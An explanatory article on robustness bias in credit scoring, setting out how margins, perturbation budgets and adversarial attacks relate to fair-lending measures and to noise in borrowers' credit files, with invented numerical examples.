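# Unequal adversarial vulnerability across demographic groups in credit models, and its bearing on fair lending

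## How a credit model decides, and what it means to move its decision

Credit scoring uses statistics on past borrowers to predict whether a new applicant will repay a loan. It goes back to 1941, when David Durand applied discriminant analysis, a method for sorting cases into classes, to instalment lending. By the 1990s the industry had settled on logistic regression, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Computer scientists have since found that many predictive models, including logistic regression, reverse a prediction after a small, well-chosen change to the input. In lending, unequal adversarial vulnerability means that such reversals are easier to cause for applicants in one demographic group than in another. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics, so this difference also raises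 a legal question.

### From application to decision

A credit model receives each application as a row of numbers and categories, called features. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab drew up with large US banks, lists the features that usually come from credit bureaus: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and recent new credit. Lenders may add facts from the application, such as income and occupation. The model turns these features into a score that ranks applicants by risk. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used general scores in the United States, run from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk.

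A lender needs a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. In FinRegLab's example, the lender approves anyone at 700 or above, rejects anyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely. Some lenders use only the score, while others add fixed rules or a human reviewer. Theorists mostly assume a single cut-off. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024), the model computes p(X), the probability that an applicant with features X will repay, and the bank approves the applicant if p(X) exceeds a threshold δ. The paper also assumes that the bank keeps the protected attribute, such as race or gender, out of the model's inputs.

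Logistic regression computes p(X) from a weighted sum of the features, w·x + b, where w contains the weights and b is a constant. An S-shaped curve converts this sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the curve always rises, a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the sum. A lender who wants a 90% chance of repayment, for example, needs a sum above ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 from b moves the cut-off to zero, so the lender can then use w·x + b as the score, approving applicants if it is positive and refusing them if it is negative.

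Much of regulated retail lending still uses models of this form. The main alternative is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) calls XGBoost, a popular version, one of the most common machine learning techniques for underwriting. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI uses across every business area, not just lending.

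### Boundary, margin and budget

Each possible application can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the set of points whose score equals the cut-off between approval and refusal. An application's margin is its distance to that boundary, in a stated unit.

A perturbation is a small change to the recorded features. A clerk may mistype a balance, an applicant may round an income up, or a third party may tamper with the file. To test a model, testers set a perturbation budget, written ε or τ, which is the largest change allowed. They then run an attack, a procedure that searches within the budget for a change that alters the decision. An upward flip turns a refusal into an approval, and a downward flip turns an approval into a refusal.

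For a linear score the margin has an exact formula. With two features the boundary w·x + b = 0 is a straight line, and with more it is the flat equivalent. The shortest path from a point to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and here that path runs along the weight vector w. A step of length t in that direction changes the score by t × ||w||, where ||w|| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The step that brings the score to zero therefore has length

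margin = |w·x + b| / ||w||.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this result to build an attack. The division by ||w|| is needed because multiplying every weight and the constant by ten would put every score ten times further from the cut-off without making any decision harder to move.

Many tests use a different budget, which lets every feature change by up to ε at once. The most damaging change then moves each feature by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite decision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that this moves a linear model's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights |w_j|. The decision can flip only if that amount is at least as large as the score's distance from zero.

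Take a model with two features, income and debt, both standardised, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average applicant. Let w = (0.8, −0.6) and b = 0, so higher income raises the score and higher debt lowers it. Since ||w|| = √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, the margin equals the absolute value of the score. An applicant whose income is 0.2 standard deviations below average and whose debt is 0.3 above it scores 0.8 × (−0.2) − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.34, so the model refuses her. Her margin is 0.34 standard deviations, and the smallest change that takes her to the boundary raises her income by 0.272 and lowers her debt by 0.204.

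The other kind of budget limits how far each feature may change. If both features may change by up to ε, her score can move by (0.8 + 0.6)ε = 1.4ε; if only income may change, it can move by 0.8ε. At ε = 0.3, these come to 0.42 and 0.24. Only the first closes her gap of 0.34, so whether she counts as easy to move depends on which features the tester allows to change. Real applications restrict this a good deal. Through income alone, she would need an increase of 0.425 standard deviations, or $17,000 if one standard deviation of income is $40,000. An approved applicant with a score of +0.34 has the same margin, so the same budget of 0.3 on both features could turn that approval into a denial.

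The figure of 1.4ε is a worst case. Suppose that clerical errors of size ε strike both features, and that each is independently as likely to go up as down. The four combinations shift the score by 1.4ε, 0.2ε, −0.2ε and −1.4ε, so the full upward shift occurs one time in four. With more features, the gap between random and worst-case shifts widens, because random errors mostly cancel while the worst-case shift keeps growing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression that misclassified 1.6% of images of handwritten 3s and 7s. After a worst-case change of 0.25 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%. An image has hundreds of pixels, though, and some bank models use only a few dozen features, so the 99% figure should not be applied to lending.

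### How an attack searches

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and no simple formula gives the margin, so an attack has to search for a change that flips the decision. It usually follows the gradient, the list of rates at which the model's loss (a measure of its error) changes as each feature changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, that one step is exactly the worst case. When the boundary is curved, the best direction can change along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the application back within the budget if a step exceeds it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues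 (2017) restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and repeatedly reached nearly the same loss. They concluded that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. Their evidence is experimental and comes from images, and PGD may still miss some flips.

DeepFool has no fixed budget. It treats the model as linear around the current point, takes the step given by the margin formula, and repeats until the decision changes. The total distance is an estimate of the margin. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests on image networks, the changes DeepFool found were typically about a fifth the size of those from FGSM, or smaller, so a cruder search makes a model look more robust than it is.

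All three methods were developed for images and suit loan data less well. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank loan application, which includes income as well as categories such as marital status and employment type. An attack can add 0.3 to a standardised income but not to a marital status. Gradient attacks also need the model's internal weights, which a lender testing its own model has but an applicant usually does not. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless applies FGSM, PGD and DeepFool to loans from the US platform Lending Club, altering only features that an applicant could change.

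In their standard form, FGSM and PGD raise the model's loss against the true outcome. If the model refuses someone who would have repaid, raising the loss lowers that person's score further, and the decision stays a refusal. To count every refused applicant whom an attack can flip to approval, a tester has to target approval instead.

Gradient methods don't work on tree ensembles. Suppose one tree adds 0.3 to the score of applicants who use less than 30% of their available credit and subtracts 0.2 from everyone else's. An applicant who goes from 45% to 31% gains nothing, while one who goes from 31% to 29% gains 0.5. The score is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. Conventional scorecards behave somewhat similarly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026)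 describes them as sorting features such as credit use into categories and giving each category a value, which the model then multiplies by a weight. The score is linear in those values, but it jumps when a raw percentage or dollar amount crosses into another category.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found the smallest change that flips a tree ensemble's decision by writing the search as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large ensemble. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, developed a faster, approximate attack. An input lands in one end-point, or leaf, of each tree, and all inputs that land in the same combination of leaves get the same score. The attack starts from a combination that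 already flips the decision and changes one leaf at a time, keeping a change if the decision stays flipped and the distance to the original input shrinks. On images of digits, it took about a quarter of a second per image, against 375 seconds for the exact method, and found changes about twice the true minimum. Two general-purpose attacks that use only the model's outputs found changes about 8 and 14 times the minimum. The margin that a researcher reports for a boosted credit model can therefore depend as much on the search method as on the model.

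Adversarial training uses the same attacks as a defence, training a model on perturbed examples so that perturbing an input doesn't change the model's decision.

### Equal approvals, equal opportunity

Margins and flips describe single applications, while the standard measures of fairness compare groups. Two of these measures recur throughout the literature on credit, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) state both in terms of loans in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Demographic parity holds if the approval rate is the same in each group. Equal opportunity, which they propose, holds if the approval rate among applicants who would repay is the same in each group. The demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity difference are the gaps between groups in these two rates. The numbers below are invented.

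| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 43 |
| Would default, and approved | 2 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 86% |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 86% |

The model approves half of each group, so the demographic parity difference is zero. The equal opportunity difference is six percentage points, because the model refuses 12 of the 60 good borrowers in group A (20%) and 7 of the 50 in group B (14%). Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. First, a model can approve both groups at the same rate while selecting less carefully in one of them. Here it approves 2 bad loans in group A and 7 in group B. Second, demographic parity rules out a model that predicts repayment perfectly, since that model would approve 60 people in group A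 and 50 in group B. Equal opportunity is hard to measure in practice because a lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes, a problem that Hurlin and colleagues discuss as selective labels. The "would repay" row is therefore partly guesswork in real data.

Hardt and colleagues call both measures oblivious, meaning that one can compute them from the decision, the outcome and the group, without knowing the features or the form of the model. Accuracy is oblivious in the same sense. None of these measures includes distance to the decision boundary, so they leave open whether two groups with equal approval rates and equal accuracy can differ in how easily their decisions are moved.

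In theory, two groups with the same table of decisions can differ in how easily their refusals become approvals. Under the earlier model, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, all fifty refused applicants in group A might score −0.1 and all fifty in group B might score −1. If each of them overstates income by 0.2 standard deviations, every score rises by 0.16. All fifty refusals in group A then become approvals and none in group B do, although the table for the original applications is the same as before. Only lending data can show whether real groups of borrowers differ like this, and by how much.

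## The view that unequal robustness is an unfairness of its own

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, called a difference of this kind robustness bias. They presented the paper at FAccT 2021, a leading computer science conference on fairness, and believed they were the first to show that subgroups can differ in robustness in a way that leads to unfairness. Under their definition, a model shows robustness bias if members of some group lie significantly closer to or farther from the decision boundary than everyone else. In other words, a model is free of robustness bias if an attacker with a given perturbation budget has no reason to target one group rather than another.

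The comparison covers only people whom the model classifies correctly, so it concerns the loss of a correct decision. It also depends on how many people have margins within the budget, which the average margin may not show. If half of a group has a margin of 0.1 and the other half a margin of 1.9, the average is 1, the same as in a group where everyone's margin is 1. A change within a budget of 0.3 could flip the decisions for half of the first group but for nobody in the second.

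### Two boundaries, one set of decisions

The paper's toy example has points in two classes, blue and green, and two subgroups, round and cross, each with members in both classes. Two classifiers both classify every point correctly, but their boundaries are in different places.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Round points within the budget | 70% | 30% |
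| Cross points within the budget | 30% | 30% |
| Robustness gap | 40 points | 0 |

The two classifiers make the same decision about every point, so every oblivious measure, such as accuracy or the equal opportunity difference, is the same for both. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias is "orthogonal and complementary" to the traditional measures, and that a developer can reduce it without necessarily doing worse on them.

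Two decision boundaries can classify everyone identically but differ in how robust they are for each group, as an invented loan example shows. In group A, good borrowers have incomes 0.1 standard deviations above average and debts 1 below, while bad borrowers have incomes 0.1 below and debts 1 above. In group B, good borrowers have incomes 1 above and debts 1 below, and bad borrowers the reverse. A lender that scores on income alone and one that scores on debt alone would both approve every good borrower and refuse every bad one, so an auditor who saw only approvals and repayments could not tell them apart. But the income rule gives everyone in group A a margin of 0.1 and everyone in group B a margin of 1, while the debt rule gives everyone a margin of 1. An attack that can shift each feature by up to 0.3 can therefore flip every decision in group A and none in group B under the income rule,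 and no decisions in either group under the debt rule.

In the toy example, 30% of the cross points lie within the budget under both classifier A and classifier B. The charge of unfairness is strong because the developer could have chosen B, which leaves the round points less exposed, without losing accuracy or making the cross points less safe. Nanda and colleagues point out that infinitely many boundaries can reach the same performance on a test set, so a developer who looks only at performance chooses among them without noticing.

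The toy example shows that equal outcomes do not guarantee equal robustness. Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020) argue in *FaiR-N* that neither kind of equality implies the other. A perfectly accurate classifier, with equal numbers of men and women in each class, passes the usual outcome-based tests even if the women it refuses lie farther from the boundary than the men it refuses. Men and women can also be equally far from the boundary on average while the model makes more errors about one sex.

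Although that is true in logic, the two gaps can still move together in real data. Sharma and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they trained a network to equalise the distances of men and women with unfavourable predictions, and to lengthen distances overall, the equal opportunity difference between the sexes fell from about 40 percentage points to 5, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.8%. A lender that reduces one gap may therefore reduce the other, but it would have to measure both to know.

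Outcome-based measures are also linked to a different kind of stability. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) connects equalised odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among those who would repay and among those who would default, with stability under changes in the mix of groups. If a model approves 80% of good borrowers in one group and 86% in another, its overall approval rate for good borrowers changes as either group's share of them grows. If the two rates were equal, the overall rate would stay the same. Because every application keeps its original features, this kind of stability does not limit how small an applicant's margin can be.

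### The experiments on images

Nanda and colleagues experimented only on images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small pictures of animals and objects, in 10 and 100 classes. Adience and UTKFace contain photographs of faces, from which the models predicted each person's age group. Adience also records gender, and UTKFace records gender and race. The researchers call predicting age from a face a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate unequal robustness.

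They began with logistic regression, for which the margin has an exact formula, and then tested five standard image networks (AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet) and a few others. For the networks, they had to estimate margins. DeepFool and a second attack, Carlini-Wagner, each find a change that flips the prediction, so the true margin is at most the size of that change. Randomised smoothing estimates a lower bound instead. It averages a model's output over many noisy copies of an image and calculates a radius within which the averaged prediction very probably stays the same.

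On UTKFace, all the fully trained networks were less robust for Black people and people aged 40 to 60 than for everyone else, and more robust for Asian people and children up to 15. Logistic regression also had a gap for Black people, but none for women. On Adience the gap for women was minor. For some age groups, such as 15 to 25 and over 60, robustness varied from one network to another. Nanda and colleagues infer that robustness bias comes partly from the data and partly from the model. When they trained several networks with a penalty for unequal robustness, the gaps shrank.

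The paper shows the sizes of these gaps in graphs and colour scales, without percentages for individual groups. In its one worked case, a pair of photographs, a change of length 0.5 altered the predicted age group of a Black woman but not that of a white man. The printed numbers mostly show how often different methods agree on which side of a gap is more robust. Across 151 groups, which include image classes as well as races and genders, each attack agreed with the exact calculation in 125 cases, or 83%. Randomised smoothing agreed in 101, or 67%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

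Some of the reported gap may also come from differences in accuracy. The networks predicted the right age group for only 66% to 71% of the UTKFace test images. The paper's summary score is the share of all a group's images that are correctly classified and have margins wider than the budget. A group with more ordinary errors therefore gets a lower score, even if its correctly classified members have margins as wide as those in other groups. The toy example avoids this problem because both its classifiers are perfectly accurate.

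Newer work still finds uneven robustness between classes of images. In *GF-Score* (2026), "cat" was the least robust CIFAR-10 class in 13 of 17 models. These results are for image classes and may not carry over to demographic groups in credit models.

### Tests on tables

Since 2020, several researchers have tried similar tests on tabular data, mostly records of income. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, attacked two models trained on Adult, changing only six numerical features, such as age and weekly hours of work. Before the attack, logistic regression predicted a high income for men 19.0 percentage points more often than for women. After changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations in each feature, the difference was 23.9 points. For a small neural network, it rose from 18.6 to 24.2 points. A demographic parity difference measured on the original records would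 not have shown this increase. Because the attack raises some predictions and lowers others, the net increase does not give the flip rate for either sex.

One of the three datasets in Sharma and colleagues' study, German Credit, covers 1,000 credit applicants, whom they split into those over 25 and those aged 25 or younger. If anyone with a favourable prediction is counted as zero, the two groups' average distances to the decision boundary differ by about 0.06 in units of the model's score, compared with about 0.7 for men and women in the Adult income data. The German test set has only 200 applicants, too few to show much about other borrowers, but the result gives no sign that the gap in the income data carries over to loans.

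### Why a margin matters to a borrower

Nanda and colleagues describe robustness bias as potentially unfair and say they tried to stay ethically neutral. Calling it an unfairness of its own requires a reason why a margin is worth having. Approved applicants have a good reason to want one, because ordinary events can turn an approval into a refusal, even if few people would gain from doing that to a stranger.

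The earlier model, with weights of 0.8 on income and −0.6 on debt, approves an applicant with a score of +0.08. If a credit bureau records her debt as 0.15 standard deviations too high, her score falls by 0.09 and she is refused. If the lender rounds incomes down to the nearest $5,000, her income of $64,900 is recorded as $60,000. With a standard deviation of $40,000, that lowers her score by 0.098, which is also enough for a refusal. If the lender retrains the model and the constant drops from 0 to −0.1, she loses the loan without any change to her file. An applicant with a score of +0.5 would keep his approval even if all three happened to him at once.

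Now suppose that the model approves 100 people in each of two groups, and that 30 in group A and 10 in group B have scores below 0.09. If the same debt error occurs at random in one in ten files in each group, group A can expect to lose three approvals and group B one, even though the clerks treat everyone alike and the approval rates were equal to begin with. The difference grows if group A's files also contain more errors. Two approved applicants who would both repay have not received quite the same thing if a clerk's error would reverse only one of the approvals.

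Mortgage data suggest that many decisions are fragile in this way. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) trained linear models to predict lenders' decisions in US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) records, then examined which predictions could reverse if some of the past decisions in the training data were wrong. If up to 0.1% were wrong, 6.1% of test applicants could get the opposite decision from a retrained model. If up to 1% were wrong, 38.7% could. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they are most likely to reverse the decision for a given applicant. Robustness also differed between groups. On census income data, predictions for men were more robust than predictions for women in four of five US states, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, and Meyer and colleagues report similar patterns for mortgages.

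### Someone has to be near the line

Any cut-off leaves some people just above it, and it may seem odd to call their position unfair. Defenders of the view can reply that they object only when one group has a larger share of its members there. In the toy example, classifier B leaves 30% of each subgroup within the budget, so it has no robustness bias.

This reply works well when a boundary like classifier B's is available, but one may not be, and Nanda and colleagues concede that equal susceptibility may be impossible. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and the true chance is about 91% for most approved applicants in group A and about 99% for most in group B. A model that estimates these chances correctly will put group A's approvals closer to the cut-off. The lender could widen group A's margins by overstating those applicants' chances, or by lowering the cut-off for everyone,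 which means making riskier loans and putting other people near the line. Here the gap is a reason to look for a better model, but it doesn't prove that the lender has wronged anyone.

The definition also allows a gap to be closed by making the safer group less safe. A third classifier that left 70% of both subgroups within the budget would show no robustness bias, although it would protect nobody better than classifier A does and would expose more of the cross points. To be plausible as a view about fairness, the definition must also require lenders to close the gap by protecting the more exposed group.

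### If nobody exploits the weakness

Disturbances occur even without attackers, which is a natural answer to the sceptic who says that a vulnerability harms nobody until somebody uses it. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, describes tests of commercial face detection systems on photographs with simulated natural noise. The systems did worse on people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit. In lending, the comparable disturbances are data errors and model updates.

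This answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but it requires evidence of a gap under ordinary disturbances, such as changes made by clerks or software updates. An attack looks for the worst possible change, so a gap under attack may not appear under ordinary disturbances. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary disturbance by training 101 models on random resamples of the same data and checking how often two of them agreed about the same person. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, the models were close to evenly split on nearly a quarter of the people, but this instability was almost identical across racial groups. On the Adult dataset, predictions were clearly less stable for men than for women.

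Worst-case tests on the same two datasets gave the opposite pattern. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) measured how many predictions provably stay the same no matter how a limited amount of bias has distorted the training data. On COMPAS, predictions for White people were robust more often than those for Black people, while on Adult the rates were roughly equal across groups. One study used decision trees and the other used forests of many trees, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, we can't safely infer from a gap under attack that ordinary errors will hurt the same group.

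Evidence from ordinary disturbances weakens the case in mortgage lending. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on 244,107 HMDA records from New York in 2017. They set aside predictions on which the retrained models disagreed too often, which removed about the same share for Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants. Across all their datasets, they rarely found that one group's predictions were systematically less stable than another's.

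## The view that the gap comes from data and score distributions

Nanda and colleagues object to where a model's decision boundary lies. But two groups can also differ in margin because their scores follow different distributions, or because the records behind the scores contain different amounts of error. Both can happen with an ordinary model and a single cut-off. On this view, a robustness gap results from these underlying differences, and the remedy is more accurate data about the people whose scores are unreliable, not a new fairness criterion. Most of the evidence comes from economists' studies of approvals and defaults, so it bears on margins only indirectly.

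### Two groups under one cut-off

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 1.0 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The perturbation budget allows any score to be moved by up to 0.25.

In group A, 84.1% of applicants score above 0 and 77.3% score above 0.25. A change within the budget can reverse the approvals of the 6.8% in between, who make up 8% of the group's approved applicants. In group B, 61.8% score above 0 and 52.0% score above 0.25, so 9.8% lie in between, or 16% of those approved. The same calculation below the cut-off gives the denials that can be flipped to approvals.

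| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 84% | 62% |
| Downward flip rate among approved applicants | 8% | 16% |
| Upward flip rate among refused applicants | 33% | 24% |
| Upward flip rate among all applicants | 5% | 9% |

Group B's approvals are twice as fragile as group A's, even though the formula, the cut-off and the budget are the same for everyone. Among refused applicants, group A's decisions are the more fragile. Its refusals come from the lower tail of its score distribution, which thins out quickly, so a third of them sit just below the cut-off. Group B has many more refusals, spread over a wider range of scores. If an auditor divides by all applicants instead of only those refused, group B has the higher upward flip rate, because so many more of its members are refused.

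The pattern in the table's first two flip rates holds whenever two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same width but different averages. Approvals are always more fragile in the group with the lower average, and refusals in the group with the higher average, wherever the lender puts the cut-off. A gap of this kind should be expected whenever average scores differ, so one can infer little about the boundary from finding it.

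### Noisier files

Average scores may differ between groups because repayment differs, but some groups' scores are also less reliable. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, joined the credit reports of 50 million anonymised US consumers to property records, data on mortgage lenders, and a marketing file from which they inferred race and ethnicity. To learn whether refused mortgage applicants would have defaulted, they checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the two years after applying.

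They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUC of 1. For VantageScore 3.0, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

Blattner and Nelson found that the gap hardly changed when they fitted a separate model for each group or gave the smaller group extra weight. Either change should have narrowed the gap if the cause were a single model fitted mostly to the majority and poorly suited to the minority. They tested both on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost.

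The contents of the credit files explained more of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. It was 0.72 for people with a serious past default and 0.82 for people with none. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file, by thickness, past default and whether the file included a mortgage. Differences in how often each group had each type of file accounted for 46% to 53% of the AUC gap, depending on the comparison.

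The remaining half is harder to fix. Most of it appears among people with no past default, and adding records of payday loans didn't shrink it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that default may simply be less predictable for people whose incomes are less stable. If so, better records can't remove all of it, because credit bureaus can't record job losses before they happen.

To estimate what the noise costs borrowers, they built a model of a lender who sees a signal s, equal to the applicant's true quality plus a random error. With a single signal, the lender's best estimate is

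estimate = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀),

where μ is the average quality in the applicant's group, h is the precision of the signal (one divided by the variance of its error) and h₀ is the precision of quality within the group. As the signal gets noisier, h falls and the estimate slides toward the group average. A borrower who is much better than average then has trouble showing it.

The fitted model uses the credit score and a second signal that represents everything else the lender knows. In this model, the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Giving minority applicants the same precision as others raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, from roughly 35%, and closed about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the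 same change added only 0.8 points, so the well-known claim that noise explains half the disparity in approvals holds for minority mortgage applicants but not for low-income ones. The result also comes from a simulation and concerns only approvals.

### Equal noise, unequal error

Noise in credit files can hurt one group more than another even if the first group's files are no less accurate. Khani and Liang (2019) prove this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. They assume that an outcome is fully determined by a person's true features, but the model sees each feature with a random error added. The errors average zero and are equally large for everyone.

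When a model has one feature and it is measured with error, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true feature and N is the variance of the error. Because part of the measured value is error, the model predicts better by giving the feature less weight. This pulls every prediction toward the overall average, so the group whose own average is farther from the overall average has the larger average error.

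In their example, the outcome equals the true feature. The larger group averages 1, a group half its size averages 4, and the error has a variance of 1. The overall variance of the true feature is 8/3, so the slope falls from 1 to 8/11. The model's predictions then average 1.27 for the larger group, 0.27 too high, and 3.45 for the smaller one, 0.55 too low.

Measuring the same people more accurately would help, and Khani and Liang suggest doing so with repeated measurements. The proof already assumes unlimited data, so adding more rows doesn't help. Telling the model which group each person belongs to removes the average error, but then two people with identical true features get different predictions, and US law keeps race out of credit models anyway. None of Khani and Liang's three datasets concerns credit. Added noise widened the gap in squared error between racial groups in data on local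 crime rates, but not between men and women in data on law school grades, where the two groups had similar features.

Their theorem is about prediction errors, and its implications for margins are mixed. Suppose the scores in the first example measure creditworthiness exactly, using a single feature, and the two groups are the same size. Adding an error with a variance of 1 to everyone's record and refitting the model reduces the feature's weight to about 53% of its original value. The group averages move from 1.0 and 0.3 to 0.84 and 0.46, and the standard deviation of scores within each group falls to 0.75.

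| Share of applicants within the budget, on either side of the cut-off | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data | 12% | 19% |
| Noisy data, if the score can move by 0.25 | 14% | 22% |
| Noisy data, if the recorded feature can move by 0.25 | 8% | 12% |

Noise brings more people in both groups close to the cut-off, measured in score units. But a clerk or an applicant alters a recorded feature, and in the noisy model a change of 0.25 in the feature moves the score by only 0.13. Measured by changes to the feature, the noisy model's decisions are harder to flip, and its robustness gap is 4 percentage points instead of 7. Cleaning up the data would make this lender's decisions more accurate, but it would also make them easier to flip and widen the robustness gap. Evidence of noisy files therefore does not show that better data would close a robustness gap.

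### How many people have thin files

A robustness test on scored applicants leaves out people without a credit score, because they have no distance to a cut-off. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) put the share of US adults with no credit record at 2.7% in December 2020, or about 7 million people. Another 9.8% had a record that a standard model could not score, because the record was out of date (5.9%) or contained too little information (3.9%). The correction also cut the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's estimate of the share with no record in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8%, largely because the original data had left out records with only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

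The correction gives no figures by race or income, but newer research does. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 91% of all people and 94% of Black people had a credit file. Black 30-year-olds had about 10 accounts on average and white 30-year-olds about 11. Thin files are therefore a weaker explanation for racial gaps among young adults than Blattner and Nelson's figures suggest. However, Blattner and Nelson studied a different group, mortgage applicants of all ages, and many people could have only one or two accounts even if the average is ten.

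The contents of the files differ much more. By age 30, 73% of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 50% of Hispanic and 36% of white people. The most common cause was an unpaid phone or utility bill that had gone to a debt collector. In 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for white, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black people.

Bakker and colleagues also compared people aged 35 to 42 who had the same score. At a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on payments within four years, so the score understates the difference in default rates between the groups. Noise could cause this by pulling the groups' average scores together, as in the example above, but so could other things. If noise is the cause, more accurate data would push the averages further apart. Black borrowers would not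 necessarily get fewer approvals, since greater precision raised minority approvals in Blattner and Nelson's simulation. But the possibility of a wider gap in average scores is another reason to doubt that better data would make margins equal.

### What the lender still chooses

Even if the data cause the whole gap, the lender is not excused. It can't repair the labour market or stop a phone company from sending a bill to collections, but it chooses the model, its features and the cut-off score, and all three affect which applicants end up near the cut-off.

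The choice of model can greatly affect approvals. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) compares several models on the same 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Under logistic regression, the approval rate of a marginalised group, which the researchers identified from surnames and postcodes, was 67% of the rate for other applicants. Under a neural network it was 58%. Reweighting the training cases to even out default rates between the groups raised this ratio to 85% and lowered AUC by 1.1 points (on a scale of 100). The researchers did not measure margins, but the ratio can't change this much on the same applications without many applicants' scores moving relative to the cut-off.

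Hurlin and colleagues found that, on one set of retail loans, most models passed gender fairness tests when gender was left out, but some highly non-linear ones failed. Training settings made a large difference to the results. In some cases, a lender could fix the problem by giving every applicant the same value for one feature, with little loss of accuracy.

Economists disagree about how far a better model can make up for poor data. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) combined a neural network with gradient boosting and trained the model on credit reports from Experian, using only the kind of information that conventional scores use. Its average AUC was about 91%, compared with 85% for a widely used score. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to the model's better handling of thin files and past defaults.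 They present the result as contradicting Blattner and Nelson, but the two findings are partly compatible. Blattner and Nelson asked whether fitting separate models would close the gap between groups, while Albanesi and Vamossy asked who gains when a stronger model replaces a conventional score. The studies do conflict on whether machine learning can predict better from a thin file. Blattner and Nelson's XGBoost model did only about as well as VantageScore, but their sample was mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy's included borrowers of every kind. Albanesi and Vamossy's data contain postcodes but not race, so their results for minorities are less certain than those for age.

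The lender's choice of features also matters. When Blattner and Nelson limited their simulated lender to credit scores, wrongful refusals rose more for disadvantaged applicants than for others. A lender that uses only the score to save time or money is relying on a noisier signal for the applicants it serves worst.

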